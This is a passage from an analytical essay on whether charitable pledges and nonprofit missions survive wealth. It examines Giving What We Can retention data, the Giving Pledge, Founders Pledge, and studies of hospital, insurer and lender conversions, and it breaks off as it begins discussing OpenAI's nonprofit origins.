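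The total given by the 2017 pledgers did not fall, so the departure of smaller donors cannot fully explain the rise in their average gift. If five people give $2,000 and five give $10,000, the average rises from $6,000 to $10,000 when the smaller donors leave, but the total falls by $10,000. Some of the pledgers who stayed must have increased their gifts, or people who began recording late must have made up the difference.

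The evaluation for 2020 to 2022 concluded from evidence like this that an average pledger's giving stayed level or rose over time, even with non-reporters counted as giving nothing. The next evaluation reversed that conclusion. Among the 1,018 people who pledged in 2020, the share recording gifts fell from 71 percent to 37 percent in three years, while the average gift rose only from $7,900 to $8,910, so giving per pledger fell by about 40 percent. Giving What We Can's latest evaluation again finds that those who stay give more as the years pass, but also that more people leave.

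In 2023, 2,844 established pledgers recorded gifts, and 18 large donors among them accounted for 22 percent of the money. These figures leave out anyone who gives more than $1 million a year on average. Charities can therefore lose more money if a few rich pledgers break their pledge than if hundreds of ordinary ones do.

### Do people with more money keep the pledge more often?

Income was the best predictor of keeping the pledge in the 2018 survey. People who earned more than $100,000 were far more likely to give 10% than people who earned less than $30,000, and Wildeford estimated that the likelihood of keeping the pledge was about 11 percentage points higher with each step up in income bracket. The correlation with exact income was weak (0.148), perhaps because a few enormous incomes distorted it. Still, there was no sign in the survey that higher earners were more tempted to break the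 pledge, even though 10% of their income was a larger sum.

One plausible reason is that giving the same percentage is easier at a higher income. If necessities cost $20,000 a year, giving a tenth of a $30,000 income takes 30 percent of what remains after necessities, compared with 12.5 percent for a $100,000 income. In the follow-up survey, several people who had given nothing blamed a lack of income, which fits this explanation.

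Ability to pay cannot fully explain who keeps giving, however. Most people in the table were in their mid-twenties when they pledged, and most presumably earned more five years later, but the share recording gifts fell from 50 to 28 percent. Any effect of higher salaries did not outweigh lost interest, new family costs or forgetting. The published tables don't include each person's income over time, so they can't be used to separate these causes.

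Selection probably explains part of the difference too. Some effective altruists choose a well-paid career to donate more, which they call earning to give. Wildeford found that these donors were more likely to keep the pledge than people who worked for charities or in research. They wanted to give before they had the salary, so the link between income and keeping the pledge doesn't show how a pay rise would affect anyone else. High earners who had lost interest had also probably stopped taking the survey.

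Pledging a percentage rather than a fixed sum also helps people keep the promise. A pledger whose salary goes from $50,000 to $100,000 must give $10,000 a year instead of $5,000, but she has $90,000 left instead of $45,000. As long as her income is rising, she can keep the pledge without lowering her standard of living.

### A raise and a fortune

A salary usually grows slowly enough for the pledger to get used to it. On $60,000, a 5 percent raise adds $300 to her yearly gift, and if she skips a year, she can make up for it the next. A founder whose shares suddenly become valuable faces the temptation to renege all at once, in a single decision about a sum she has had no practice giving away. If she reneges, she may never have another payday like it to make up for the missed gift.

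The wording of the pledge also becomes much less clear. Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?* generally defines income as salary, wages or self-employed earnings, and suggests using the government's definition when that gives a strange result. *What should income mean in pledging?* pointed out that the official guidance in 2017 explicitly excluded investment income, and argued that such income should count.

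Suppose a founder earns $150,000 a year and holds shares worth $40 million. On the narrowest reading of the pledge, she owes a tenth of her salary, or $15,000. If she sells all her shares and the tax authority counts the proceeds as income, she owes $4 million. Giving What We Can has also added an optional wealth pledge for people whose resources, in its words, "don't exist as income". At the suggested rate of 2.5 percent, she would owe $1 million a year while her wealth stayed at that level. But the organisation's *What is "wealth" and how can I include it in my pledge?* excludes stock options and holdings that the owner cannot sell, so she might owe nothing on her shares until the company lists.

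Giving What We Can asks members to follow the spirit of the pledge, which makes the $15,000 reading hard to defend. A founder who preferred that reading could still say she had kept her promise as written. On an ordinary salary the readings differ little, so few people have reason to argue about them.

People may be more likely to keep a giving pledge if they have already experienced the cost. Giving What We Can also offers a trial pledge, which lets people give a smaller share for a limited time. About 10 percent of the 4,892 trial pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 led to a full pledge, and the organisation reports that these people stay much longer than the average pledger. The trial may have taught them to live on less, or it may just have screened out everyone who disliked it. Founders can't take a comparable trial because they can't practise giving away millions before they have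 the money.

Several people who now give more than $1 million a year told Giving What We Can that it influences how much they give, so some pledgers do keep giving at that level. The retention tables don't show how common this is, because they exclude anyone who gives more than $1 million a year on average. They also don't separate pledgers who stopped giving after becoming rich from those who lost interest while earning an ordinary salary.

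## The Giving Pledge and Founders Pledge: promises by the newly rich

Two other pledges are for people who have, or may one day have, millions to give. The Giving Pledge asks billionaires to promise at least half their wealth to charity. Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs to promise a share of what they make from selling their company, often years before anyone offers to buy it.

### Half a fortune, in life or at death

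Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in August 2010 with 40 signatories, who could fulfil it while living or through their wills. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised to give away more than 99 percent of his wealth "during my lifetime or at death". Fortune (2025) reported that the organisation describes the pledge as a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

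The Giving Pledge doesn't track what its signatories give. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, using tax filings, press reports and Forbes's wealth estimates. They work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. They counted 256 individuals, couples and families who had signed by mid-2025, 194 of them American.

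The study focuses on the 57 American signatories from 2010. Fourteen had died, 11 were alive but no longer billionaires, and 32 were still billionaires. Of these 32, only Laura and John Arnold had given away half. They had given an estimated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. On average, the 32 had given 17.8 percent, and 29 of them were richer than when they signed. Their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent to $908 billion, or by 166 percent after inflation.

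These figures make the 2010 signatories look less generous than they were, because they cover only the 32 who were still billionaires and leave out the 11 who had dropped off the billionaires list. Collins and colleagues think seven of those 11 dropped off largely because of their giving. David and Barbara Green, for example, gave away ownership of their retail chain, Hobby Lobby.

### How a fortune outgrows its owner's gifts

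Collins and colleagues measure progress by dividing what someone has given by the sum of those gifts and their remaining wealth. They blame many of the shortfalls on fortunes that grew too fast. If a fortune grows by a fraction g each year and its owner then gives away a fraction s, it is multiplied each year by

(1 + g) × (1 − s).

If a fortune grows 10 percent a year and its owner gives away 5 percent of it each year, it still grows by 4.5 percent a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). It shrinks only if the owner gives away more than 9.1 percent every year. The table shows a hypothetical $10 billion fortune after 15 years of 10 percent growth.

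| Share given each year | Total given | Fortune left | Progress by the study's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.9 billion | $30.9 billion | 16% |
| 5% | $11.4 billion | $19.4 billion | 37% |
| 7% | $13.6 billion | $14.1 billion | 49% |
| 10% | $15.4 billion | $8.6 billion | 64% |

The owner who gives 5 percent a year has given away more than the original fortune and still has almost twice that fortune left, so the gifts are well short of half. The assumed growth of 10 percent a year is close to what happened, since the 32 fortunes grew by about 9.4 percent a year after gifts, with compounding. The study's average of almost 19 percent a year ignores compounding, because it divides the total growth of 283 percent by 15 years.

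MacKenzie Scott, who signed the Giving Pledge in 2019 after a divorce settlement worth $38 billion, has given away $26 billion (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). Yet she was still worth about $40 billion in December 2025 (Lake, 2025, *'Have they given enough? No'*).

Growth in wealth explains some shortfalls much better than others. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan had $4 billion when they signed and have given an estimated $9.8 billion, nearly five times the half they would have owed then. But their fortune had reached $243 billion by July 2025, so by the study's measure they had given about 4 percent. Larry Ellison, the cofounder of Oracle, had given just over $1 billion and was worth $162 billion. The study's growth figure implies that he had about $28 billion in 2010, so his known gifts are a small part of the roughly $14 billion he would have owed then. He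 may still give the rest through his will.

The study's measure also understates early gifts, because it counts each gift at its value when it was made but the remaining fortune at today's value. If someone with $10 billion in shares gives half away at once and the other half grows tenfold to $50 billion, the measure counts that person as having given away only about 9 percent. The pledge doesn't make clear whether such a donor has fulfilled it or owes half of the new money too.

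Buffett's record depends heavily on this choice. In 2006 he set aside shares worth $36 billion, 83 percent of his wealth, and began giving the Gates Foundation 5 percent of the remaining shares each year. Twenty gifts on that schedule transfer 64 percent of the shares, or a little over half of his 2006 wealth. By the study's measure, his $55 billion of gifts by 2024 came to only 25 percent. Lake (2026) reported in *Warren Buffett is giving $5.4 billion to his family foundations for Thanksgiving* that he still held shares worth more than $160 billion after giving another $5.4 billion in November 2026.

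Even when a donor sets a deadline, assets can grow almost as fast as they are given away. In May 2025 Gates promised to give 99 percent of his Microsoft stock to his foundation over 20 years and then close the foundation. The stock and the foundation's assets were worth about $182 billion, and the foundation planned to spend $9 billion to $10 billion a year. Growth of 5 percent a year would add about $9 billion, so the planned spending would barely reduce the total.

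### Gifts that have not reached a charity yet

Collins and colleagues estimate that the original signatories have given $206 billion, of which $164 billion, or 80 percent, went to private foundations, which the donor or the donor's family usually controls. The researchers traced another $5 billion to donor-advised funds, but the true figure is probably higher because these funds don't disclose their donors. The remaining $37 billion or so, about 18 percent, went to working charities and everything else.

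Money in a foundation counts toward the pledge, and the donor can't take it back. US law requires foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, and the foundations of the living original signatories paid out a median of 9.2 percent in 2023. But a foundation can meet the legal minimum by paying into a donor-advised fund, where the money may again sit unspent. From 2014 to 2023, the foundation of Paul Singer, founder of the hedge fund Elliott, put 73 percent of its grants into such funds.

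According to Fortune, the Giving Pledge replied that the study used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The researchers concede that their data are incomplete, because many donors give anonymously or through private companies. But they did count gifts to foundations. The Arnolds, the only success they found among the 32, gave mostly to their own foundations.

### Signatories who have died

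The pledge allows signatories to give at death, so no living signatory has missed a deadline. Under the four outcomes, they have neither kept nor broken the pledge. It can be tested only on signatories who have died, and Collins and colleagues found 22 of them in the United States.

Of the 22 deceased pledgers in the study, eight had given away at least half of their wealth, including the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion while alive. Thirteen had given less than half, though some of their estates remain unsettled. The average was 43 percent. These numbers are rough. The two groups leave one pledger unaccounted for, and the study reports a combined wealth at death of $43.4 billion for all 22 but $59 billion for just 14 of them.

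Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen died in 2018 with $20 billion, having given away $2 billion. Almost $1 billion from his estate has gone to his foundation, and it may take years to learn what happens to the rest. David Rockefeller had planned to leave most of his wealth to charity, but trusts for his children held most of his $3.3 billion estate, and he gave about a third. Albert Ueltschi, who made his fortune in aviation training, signed the pledge a month before his death in 2012. His will would have left charities nothing if there had been no estate tax when he died.

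Signatories who have died no longer need anyone's trust, and the relatives who might want to protect the family's name often inherit whatever doesn't go to charity. A promise due at death therefore depends mostly on the will, which the signatory can rewrite privately at any time before then.

### New signings and calls to "unsign"

Angelo (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* that four people or families signed the Giving Pledge in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, calls the pledge an "Epstein-adjacent, fake boomer club" and says he has "gently encouraged" signatories to withdraw. He urged Elon Musk, who signed in 2012, to withdraw, warning that the money would go to "left-wing nonprofits that will be chosen by Bill Gates".

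Thiel says most of the signatories he has talked to regret signing, but Angelo names nobody who has withdrawn. The Giving Pledge removed at least two people from its website: Sam Bankman-Fried, after prosecutors charged him with fraud, and the banker T. Denny Sanford, after documents from a criminal investigation became public. Neither man asked to leave because his fortune had grown.

French Gates, by contrast, answered no when asked whether the signatories had given enough. Taryn Jensen, the pledge's interim lead, told Angelo that many signatories have already met their commitments and others are working toward them. Outsiders can't check this because there is no published list of who has met them. Despite his study's findings, Chuck Collins doesn't think the pledge should shut down, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025).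 He and his colleagues want signatories to give while they are alive, as Feeney did.

Buffett changed one large promise in 2026, but apparently not because of money. *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) describes his promise of yearly gifts to the foundation as a "lifetime" pledge. In June he paused the gifts to await a review of the foundation's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In July he gave roughly $6 billion to four family foundations instead, and in November he wrote that all his remaining shares would go to those four. He kept his promise to give the money away but changed who would receive it.

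The investor George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge but has given away an estimated 76 percent of his fortune, Lake reports. His record alone can't show that the pledge has no effect, but generous people may sign because they already intend to give.

### A share of the sale

Founders Pledge began in London's technology scene in 2015 and asks for much less than the Giving Pledge. Its members originally promised at least 2 percent of their personal proceeds from selling their company, according to Talks.cam's *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years*. The minimum is now 5 percent and the average pledge is over 10 percent, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*. Members can promise a higher percentage above a threshold, such as 10 percent up to a certain sum and 50 percent beyond it.

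The pledge takes effect at a "liquidity event", such as a sale of the company that turns the founder's shares into money, and is void if the company fails. Hoble explains in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that many members sign at the seed stage, when a start-up is raising its first money, and that signing takes two minutes. They can also choose a charity later, as Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, pointed out when recommending the scheme in *YC and Founders Pledge* (2016).

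These terms leave less room than an income pledge does for argument over what a founder owes on her shares. A founder who promised 5 percent of her proceeds and sold shares worth $40 million would owe $2 million and keep $38 million before tax. She would have agreed to that split before she had the money, and the sale would give her the cash to pay.

The Founders Pledge may be a contract, though public descriptions of it differ. 80,000 Hours' *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations* (2015) reported $64 million in "legally binding pledges of equity" within eight months. EA Funds, which collects donations for effective altruist causes, also describes the promise that every member makes on joining as legally binding. In its current FAQ, Founders Pledge calls the pledge "a personal commitment" and does not say whether it is legally binding. If it is, Founders Pledge could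 sue a member who refuses to pay, but it would probably hesitate because it relies on goodwill to recruit founders.

Although a sale is a clear trigger for the pledge, the FAQ sets no deadline for payment afterwards, and Hoble assures founders that they need not give anything "until you're ready". Members can also fulfil the pledge by paying into a donor-advised fund or their own foundation.

The Giving Pledge's minimum share is ten times that of Founders Pledge, and its signatories are already used to owning the money when they promise it. They can postpone giving for the rest of their lives without breaking their word, whereas a Founders Pledge member who sells a company and never gives has plainly broken her promise. Anthropic's founders, like Founders Pledge members, made their revocable pledge of 80 percent before the payoff.

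### Twelve billion pledged, two billion given

As of March 2026, Founders Pledge's members had pledged over $12 billion and donated more than $1.8 billion, according to its brochure *Give more, better*. Its web page *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of* reports donations of over $2 billion from more than 2,200 members. In 2025, Founders Pledge counted 241 new members, $1.5 billion in new pledges and $359 million moved to the charitable sector.

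The $1.8 billion donated is 15 percent of the $12 billion pledged, but that is not the share of members who kept their promise, because many have not sold their companies and some never will. A fair rate would compare donations with the amount that has fallen due, which the published totals don't include. The totals also don't show how many members sold a company and gave nothing, or negotiated a smaller share.

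Some pledged money may have dropped out of the total. The total stood at more than $11.5 billion in April 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*. Eleven months later it was only about half a billion dollars higher, despite the $1.5 billion in new pledges counted for 2025. Rounding and the different dates could explain much of the gap, as could falling company values or failed start-ups, whose founders owe nothing. The totals would also look much the same if some members had quietly backed out after a sale.

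## Hospitals, health insurers and lenders that turned from nonprofit to for-profit

The directors of a US nonprofit can sell its hospital or insurance business to a company that will run it for profit. They can't keep the proceeds, as a founder who goes back on a giving pledge can, because the nonprofit's assets must permanently serve a tax-exempt purpose. Hundreds of hospitals have become for-profit since 1990, and so have health insurers in at least 11 states. With so many cases, researchers can compare organisations that converted with similar ones that didn't, and look for mission drift, an organisation's gradual move from its stated purpose toward revenue.

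### How a conversion works

Suppose a nonprofit hospital has adjusted earnings of $20 million a year. *Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (1997), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that appraisers commonly multiplied such earnings by six, so a buyer might pay $120 million. If the seller uses $20 million to repay debts, the other $100 million must still serve charity, and it usually goes to a new foundation. If the foundation spends 5 percent of that a year, it could fund $5 million worth of clinics or vaccinations. The hospital itself no longer has to serve a charitable purpose, because the rule protects only the money from the sale. The same rule applied to OpenAI's later restructuring.

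GAO examined 14 conversions from 1993 to 1996, with prices from $16 million to $212 million. Twelve of the sellers put the proceeds into charitable foundations. Most of these foundations worked on health, but one paid for an aerospace programme and a centre for arts, education and technology.

Most of the sale agreements also required the buyer to keep treating patients who could not pay. But GAO found that the boards of the new for-profit hospitals were typically responsible for checking compliance, even though they stood to gain from violations. A seller might be able to sue, but a nonprofit that has sold its only hospital may have nobody left to notice a violation.

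Outside supervision comes mainly from the state attorney general, who oversees charities. Attorneys general reviewed nine of the 14 conversions, and one rejected a plan to spend the proceeds in a way that would have benefited the new for-profit hospital. By August 1997, 24 states had passed laws specifically on conversions.

California has one of the more detailed laws. Its Corporations Code requires a nonprofit to get the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material part of a health facility's assets to a for-profit company. The attorney general must hold a public meeting, and considers whether the price is fair, whether any private person would profit improperly, and how the deal would affect local care. Since 2018 the law has also explicitly allowed the attorney general to enforce conditions in court, so a court could order a buyer to keep an emergency room open if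 the buyer had agreed to that condition.

### What happened to hospitals

Hospitals often convert because they are running out of money. One that closes its psychiatric ward after converting might have closed it anyway, and one whose finances improve might have recovered without converting. Researchers therefore have to separate the effects of the conversion from those of the financial trouble that led to it.

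A 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha in the medical journal JAMA compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not, and found little harm. According to Healio's *Converted for-profit hospitals improved revenues, not outcomes* (2014), profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. The death rate among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, barely changed in either group. The share of patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by 0.2 points at converted hospitals and rose by 0.4 points at the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

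The researchers matched hospitals by size, teaching status and region. But The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* points out that the converted hospitals had started with lower margins, so matching only partly separates the effects of conversion from those of earlier financial trouble. Some of the financial improvement may have been an ordinary recovery, and new money from the buyers may have hidden harm from a stronger profit motive. The study also had no reliable measure of charity care and could not rule out a decline.

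Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) reported Jha's conclusion that focusing on for-profit or nonprofit status is "a distraction" if the goal is better hospital care. That is a reasonable reading of the death rates, but Medicare pays for its patients, so a hospital seeking profit has less reason to avoid them than to avoid people who cannot pay.

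Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, used differences between state laws to separate the effect of conversion from the effect of a hospital's earlier troubles. Some states require approval from the attorney general or another agency before a hospital can convert, and hospitals in states with more of these hurdles convert less often. Legislatures don't pass such laws because one particular hospital is in debt, so if the laws affect hospitals only by making conversion harder, comparing hospitals under stricter and looser laws isolates the effect of conversion. Herpfer and colleagues found no sign that the laws also changed other mergers or local competition.

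Of the 5,064 hospitals in the sample, 509 converted between 1991 and 2019. Conversion reduced emergency-room spending, the number of days Medicaid patients spent in hospital, and the number of nonsurgical intensive-care beds. It increased the number of surgical intensive-care beds, which bring in more money. Medicaid covered only 87 cents of each dollar that hospitals spent on its patients in 2017. Nearby nonprofit hospitals received more emergency patients after a conversion, although this result came from a simpler before-and-after comparison.

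The sizes of the main estimates are hard to believe, however. A rise of one standard deviation in the likelihood of being for-profit was estimated to cut emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, more than the average of about $40,000. Going from nonprofit to for-profit is a change of at least two standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable cannot exceed 0.5, so the estimate implies that a conversion cuts spending by at least $110,000 per bed. Herpfer and colleagues suggest that the estimate reflects hospitals in serious financial trouble, whose conversions depended most on the law. If so, the method removes less of the influence of earlier trouble than it seems to, and the direction of these results is more credible than their size.

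Converted hospitals did not become significantly more profitable overall, because they received less in donations and grants and lost their tax exemption. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, that the comparison "looks like a wash" once these benefits are included. To qualify for the exemption, a hospital must, among other things, run an emergency room open to everyone and treat Medicaid patients, the kinds of service that converted hospitals cut. Nonprofit hospitals may therefore have kept their mission partly to keep the exemption. The exemption was part of v, the yearly value of staying faithful in the self-enforcement condition, and a hospital that converted no longer had it to lose.

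In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 government hospitals that passed to private operators between 2000 and 2018. After the change, the number of patients fell by 8.4 percent, and the number of Medicaid patients fell by nearly 15 percent. These hospitals had followed the same trends as those that stayed public until the change, and diverged immediately afterwards. Earlier trouble is therefore a less likely explanation for the declines, although governments still chose which hospitals to hand over.

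In a revised version, Duggan and colleagues also found higher death rates among elderly patients. They estimated that by the end of the period, the 258 privatisations were causing about 920 additional deaths and saving local governments $694 million each year, or roughly $750,000 per additional death. Because these hospitals had been public rather than private charities, the results show the effects a stronger focus on profit can have but don't measure the effect of giving up nonprofit status.

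### Private-equity buyers

Private-equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of borrowing, and usually sell them within a few years. *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* (Miller) describes a study of Medicare patients by Sneha Kannan, Zirui Song and colleagues. *When private equity buys hospitals* (Sevilir, 2025) reports much more favourable results from Sevilir's study with Janet Gao and Yongseok Kim. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) examines births that Medicaid paid for.

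| Account of the study | Hospitals bought | Patients' health | Staff | Low-income patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | 49 | 7 more deaths per 10,000 emergency visits, up from 52 | Emergency-room salary spending down 18% | No result reported |
| Sevilir | 610 | No change in deaths from heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia | Medical staff down 16% at first, then recovered; administrators down 20% | No shift toward wealthier patients |
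| Jiao | 66 | No change in severe complications of childbirth | Not studied | Share of the region's Medicaid births down 12% |

The findings on deaths conflict less than they seem to, because Kannan and Song's team counted deaths after all kinds of emergency visits, while Sevilir's team looked at three diagnoses, for which hospitals have standard treatments. Staff cuts could harm patients more in a crowded emergency room than on a heart ward.

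The objection that hospitals were already in financial trouble is weaker for these studies, because Song and other colleagues had found that private-equity firms tend to buy financially healthier hospitals. All three teams compared the purchased hospitals with similar ones, but the two groups may still have differed in ways that nobody measured. Most of the purchases were not conversions from nonprofit to for-profit. In Jiao's sample, 45 of the 66 hospitals were already for-profit.

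That mix allows a rough comparison, since the nonprofit and for-profit hospitals got the same type of new owner. The share of Medicaid births fell 15 percent at former nonprofits, compared with 6 percent at hospitals that had always been for-profit. Sevilir reports a similar contrast in staffing, where former nonprofits cut administrative jobs by 33 percent and cuts elsewhere were minimal. Conversion could explain the larger changes at the former nonprofits, but Jiao's sample included only 17 of them.

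### Blue Cross plans

Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans sold health insurance as nonprofits for decades. Lieber (2017) explains in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?* that the public expected these plans, in return for their tax exemptions, to cover people whom other insurers turned away. In the 1990s and 2000s, many plans became for-profit, often so they could sell shares.

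These conversions created foundations with endowments of millions and sometimes billions of dollars, according to Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, a guide for community groups. The conversion of Blue Cross of California led to two of the best known, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Colorado plan first considered paying its past and current policyholders, but decided against it as impractical. *Who's minding the store?* reports that the plan intended to give an independent foundation everything it raised from its first sale of shares.

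*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny 2019) studied health insurers' conversions from nonprofit to for-profit in 11 states and 28 local markets. Where the converting plan had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. An earlier version by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan found no significant effect on average premiums across all the markets.

The rise suggests that the nonprofit plans had been restraining their prices. A dominant insurer's customers had few alternatives, so it could have charged more before converting, but it didn't until it had shareholders. Its rivals could then raise their own prices without losing many customers.

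This design separates the effects of conversion from those of earlier financial trouble better than most. A plan that converted because it was short of money would have had reason to raise prices everywhere, but the increases appeared where the plan had market power. Still, places with a dominant insurer may differ from other places in ways that also affect premiums.

Some people benefited from the conversions. Lieber found that people were 1.4 percentage points more likely to have insurance five years after a conversion, reducing the number of uninsured people by 9 percent. Part of this increase in coverage may have come from Medicaid. Dafny found that more people enrolled in it where premiums rose, apparently including families who had previously bought private insurance. But Lieber also found signs that insurers were selecting healthier customers more often, so the people whom Blue Cross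 had once promised to cover may have lost out.

### Compartamos

Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a nonprofit that used grants from aid organisations to make very small loans to poor people. According to Rosenberg (2010), a consultant to the microfinance research centre CGAP, it became a private company to get the licence it needed to expand. By the end of 2006 it had 616,000 borrowers, many of whom paid interest of around 100 percent a year.

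In April 2007 the owners of Banco Compartamos sold 29.9 percent of their shares on the stock exchange. *Oferta Pública Inicial de Banco Compartamos* (2007) describes this as a secondary offering, so the money went to the owners and did not fund new loans. Rubin puts the sale at $458 million, which implies the whole bank was worth about $1.5 billion.

| Owner before the sale | Share | Value at the sale price |
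|---|---|---|
| Compartamos's original nonprofit | 39.2% | $600 million |
| Fund run by ACCION, a US microfinance nonprofit | 18.1% | $277 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $162 million |
| Directors and managers | 23.7% | $363 million |
| Other private Mexican investors | 8.5% | $130 million |

The ownership figures come from CGAP (2007), and CGAP had been an early donor. Together, these investors had paid about $6 million for their shares between 1998 and 2000, so the value of their stake had grown roughly 250-fold.

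Figures in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance* (Salmon, 2007) show how that was possible. Compartamos earned more than 50 percent a year on its owners' capital, and buyers paid 27 times its yearly earnings, so they paid at least 13 times the owners' capital (27 × 0.5 = 13.5). That capital must have been around $110 million, or almost 20 times what the investors had put in. Most of the increase presumably came from profits they had left in the business. Borrowers' interest produced those profits and led buyers to pay a high price for the shares.

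Muhammad Yunus, who shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with Grameen Bank, the microlender he founded, condemned the Compartamos sale. Alex Counts, president of the Grameen Foundation, complained that the poor clients produced the profits "but they were excluded from them". Cantina Communications' *For good and for profit* (2008) quotes a press report that Compartamos kept its interest rates high even though its costs fell after it became for-profit in 2000. If that is right, the company did not need to raise its prices to drift from its mission, because the savings went to its owners instead of its borrowers.

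According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, supporters of the sale wanted a fast-growing commercial industry that reached millions more borrowers each year, while critics objected to fortunes made from loans at such rates. A small loan costs nearly as much to arrange as a large one, so even a lender that makes no profit must charge a high rate. About two thirds of the shares belonged to nonprofits or to the World Bank's investment arm, which could use their gains for other development work.

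Those points justify high rates and some profit, but they don't show that Compartamos needed a 50 percent return to keep growing. If it could have grown as fast with lower rates, its borrowers paid for the owners' gains and got nothing extra in return. Nobody can tell from one bank's history whether it could have, because there is no matching lender that stayed nonprofit to compare it with.

### edX and the .org registry

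In 2021 Harvard and MIT sold edX, the nonprofit online course platform they had founded, to the for-profit company 2U for $800 million. As in most hospital sales, the proceeds went to a nonprofit, now called Axim Collaborative. 2U filed for bankruptcy in 2024, and its creditors took it over. The charitable money was safe by then, but edX went through the bankruptcy with its new owner. The case has no comparison group, and it is better evidence about 2U's debts than about how for-profit ownership changed the courses.

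Debt was also one reason a larger sale fell through. Public Interest Registry, the nonprofit that manages internet addresses ending in .org, belonged to another nonprofit, the Internet Society, which agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private-equity firm, for $1.13 billion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), the registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Most of its customers were organisations that had built their websites, email addresses and reputations around a .org address and could not easily move.

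The sale needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system. To win it, Ethos offered "Public Interest Commitments", which it said would be legally binding through the registry's contract with ICANN. It also offered a council to oversee them. ICANN's board doubted the council would be independent of the new company's financial interests. It also did not think ICANN should have to keep the registry accountable to its community.

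California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had authority over ICANN because it is a California nonprofit. He pointed to its founding articles, which state that it is not organised for anyone's private gain. On 15 April 2020 he sent the board a letter urging it to reject the sale. CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California's Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020) reports that the letter arrived just hours before the board was due to meet and decide. The board postponed its decision and refused consent two weeks later. The letter probably mattered, since the board listed the attorney general's views among many things it had considered, but it is unknown how the board would have voted without it.

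Even if ICANN had agreed, the .org registry would still have needed a Pennsylvania court's approval to become a for-profit company, Domain Name Wire reported. Ethos had therefore offered its commitments while several outsiders could still block the deal. Hospital buyers in the 1990s often made similar promises about charity care and then monitored their own compliance.

### Customers who could not leave

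Conversions seem to have done the most harm where customers had few alternatives. Premiums rose where the converting Blue Cross plan was dominant. Duggan and colleagues found a similar pattern when government hospitals were privatised. Where a few hospitals controlled most of the market, the total number of Medicaid patients in hospital fell by 12 percent. They found no fall in more competitive markets, apparently because other hospitals took the patients. Herpfer and colleagues found that, in areas with a single hospital, conversion raised Medicare spending per person but did not change the death rate.

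The evidence is less clear on whether purpose also changes more where quality is hard to observe. Studies generally linked hospital conversions in the 1990s to higher death rates, but Joynt, Orav and Jha found no such link for conversions from 2003 to 2010. In between, the government had begun publishing hospitals' quality scores, which may have made it riskier to let care get worse. But buyers, hospitals and medicine had also changed.

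Nursing homes are a good place to look for this effect because many residents are too frail or confused to judge their care or to move. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports that, in studies from the United States and Sweden, some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit. These studies do not fully separate the effect of conversion from the effects of other differences between the homes. Homes that changed from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved both before and after the change, so at least some of their improvement had causes other than the new legal form.

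Patient satisfaction doesn't fit well with the idea that visibility protects quality. It fell after conversions in Herpfer's data, though that simple comparison doesn't remove the effect of earlier trouble at the hospitals. It also fell after private-equity purchases in Sevilir's data. Patients can easily tell whether a nurse listens to them, but someone who arrives by ambulance can't switch hospitals over it and may never need that hospital again.

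## OpenAI's charter and its change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT chatbot, promised what it would do if it became enormously valuable, as few hospitals that convert have done. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with donors and no product, and by June 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In between, its leaders limited what investors could earn and promised to stop competing if a careful rival got close to success first.

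### Before there were investors

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders, among them Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, announced that they would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million, including $38 million from Musk. The shortfall helps explain why OpenAI sought investors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 alone, ten times the full pledge.

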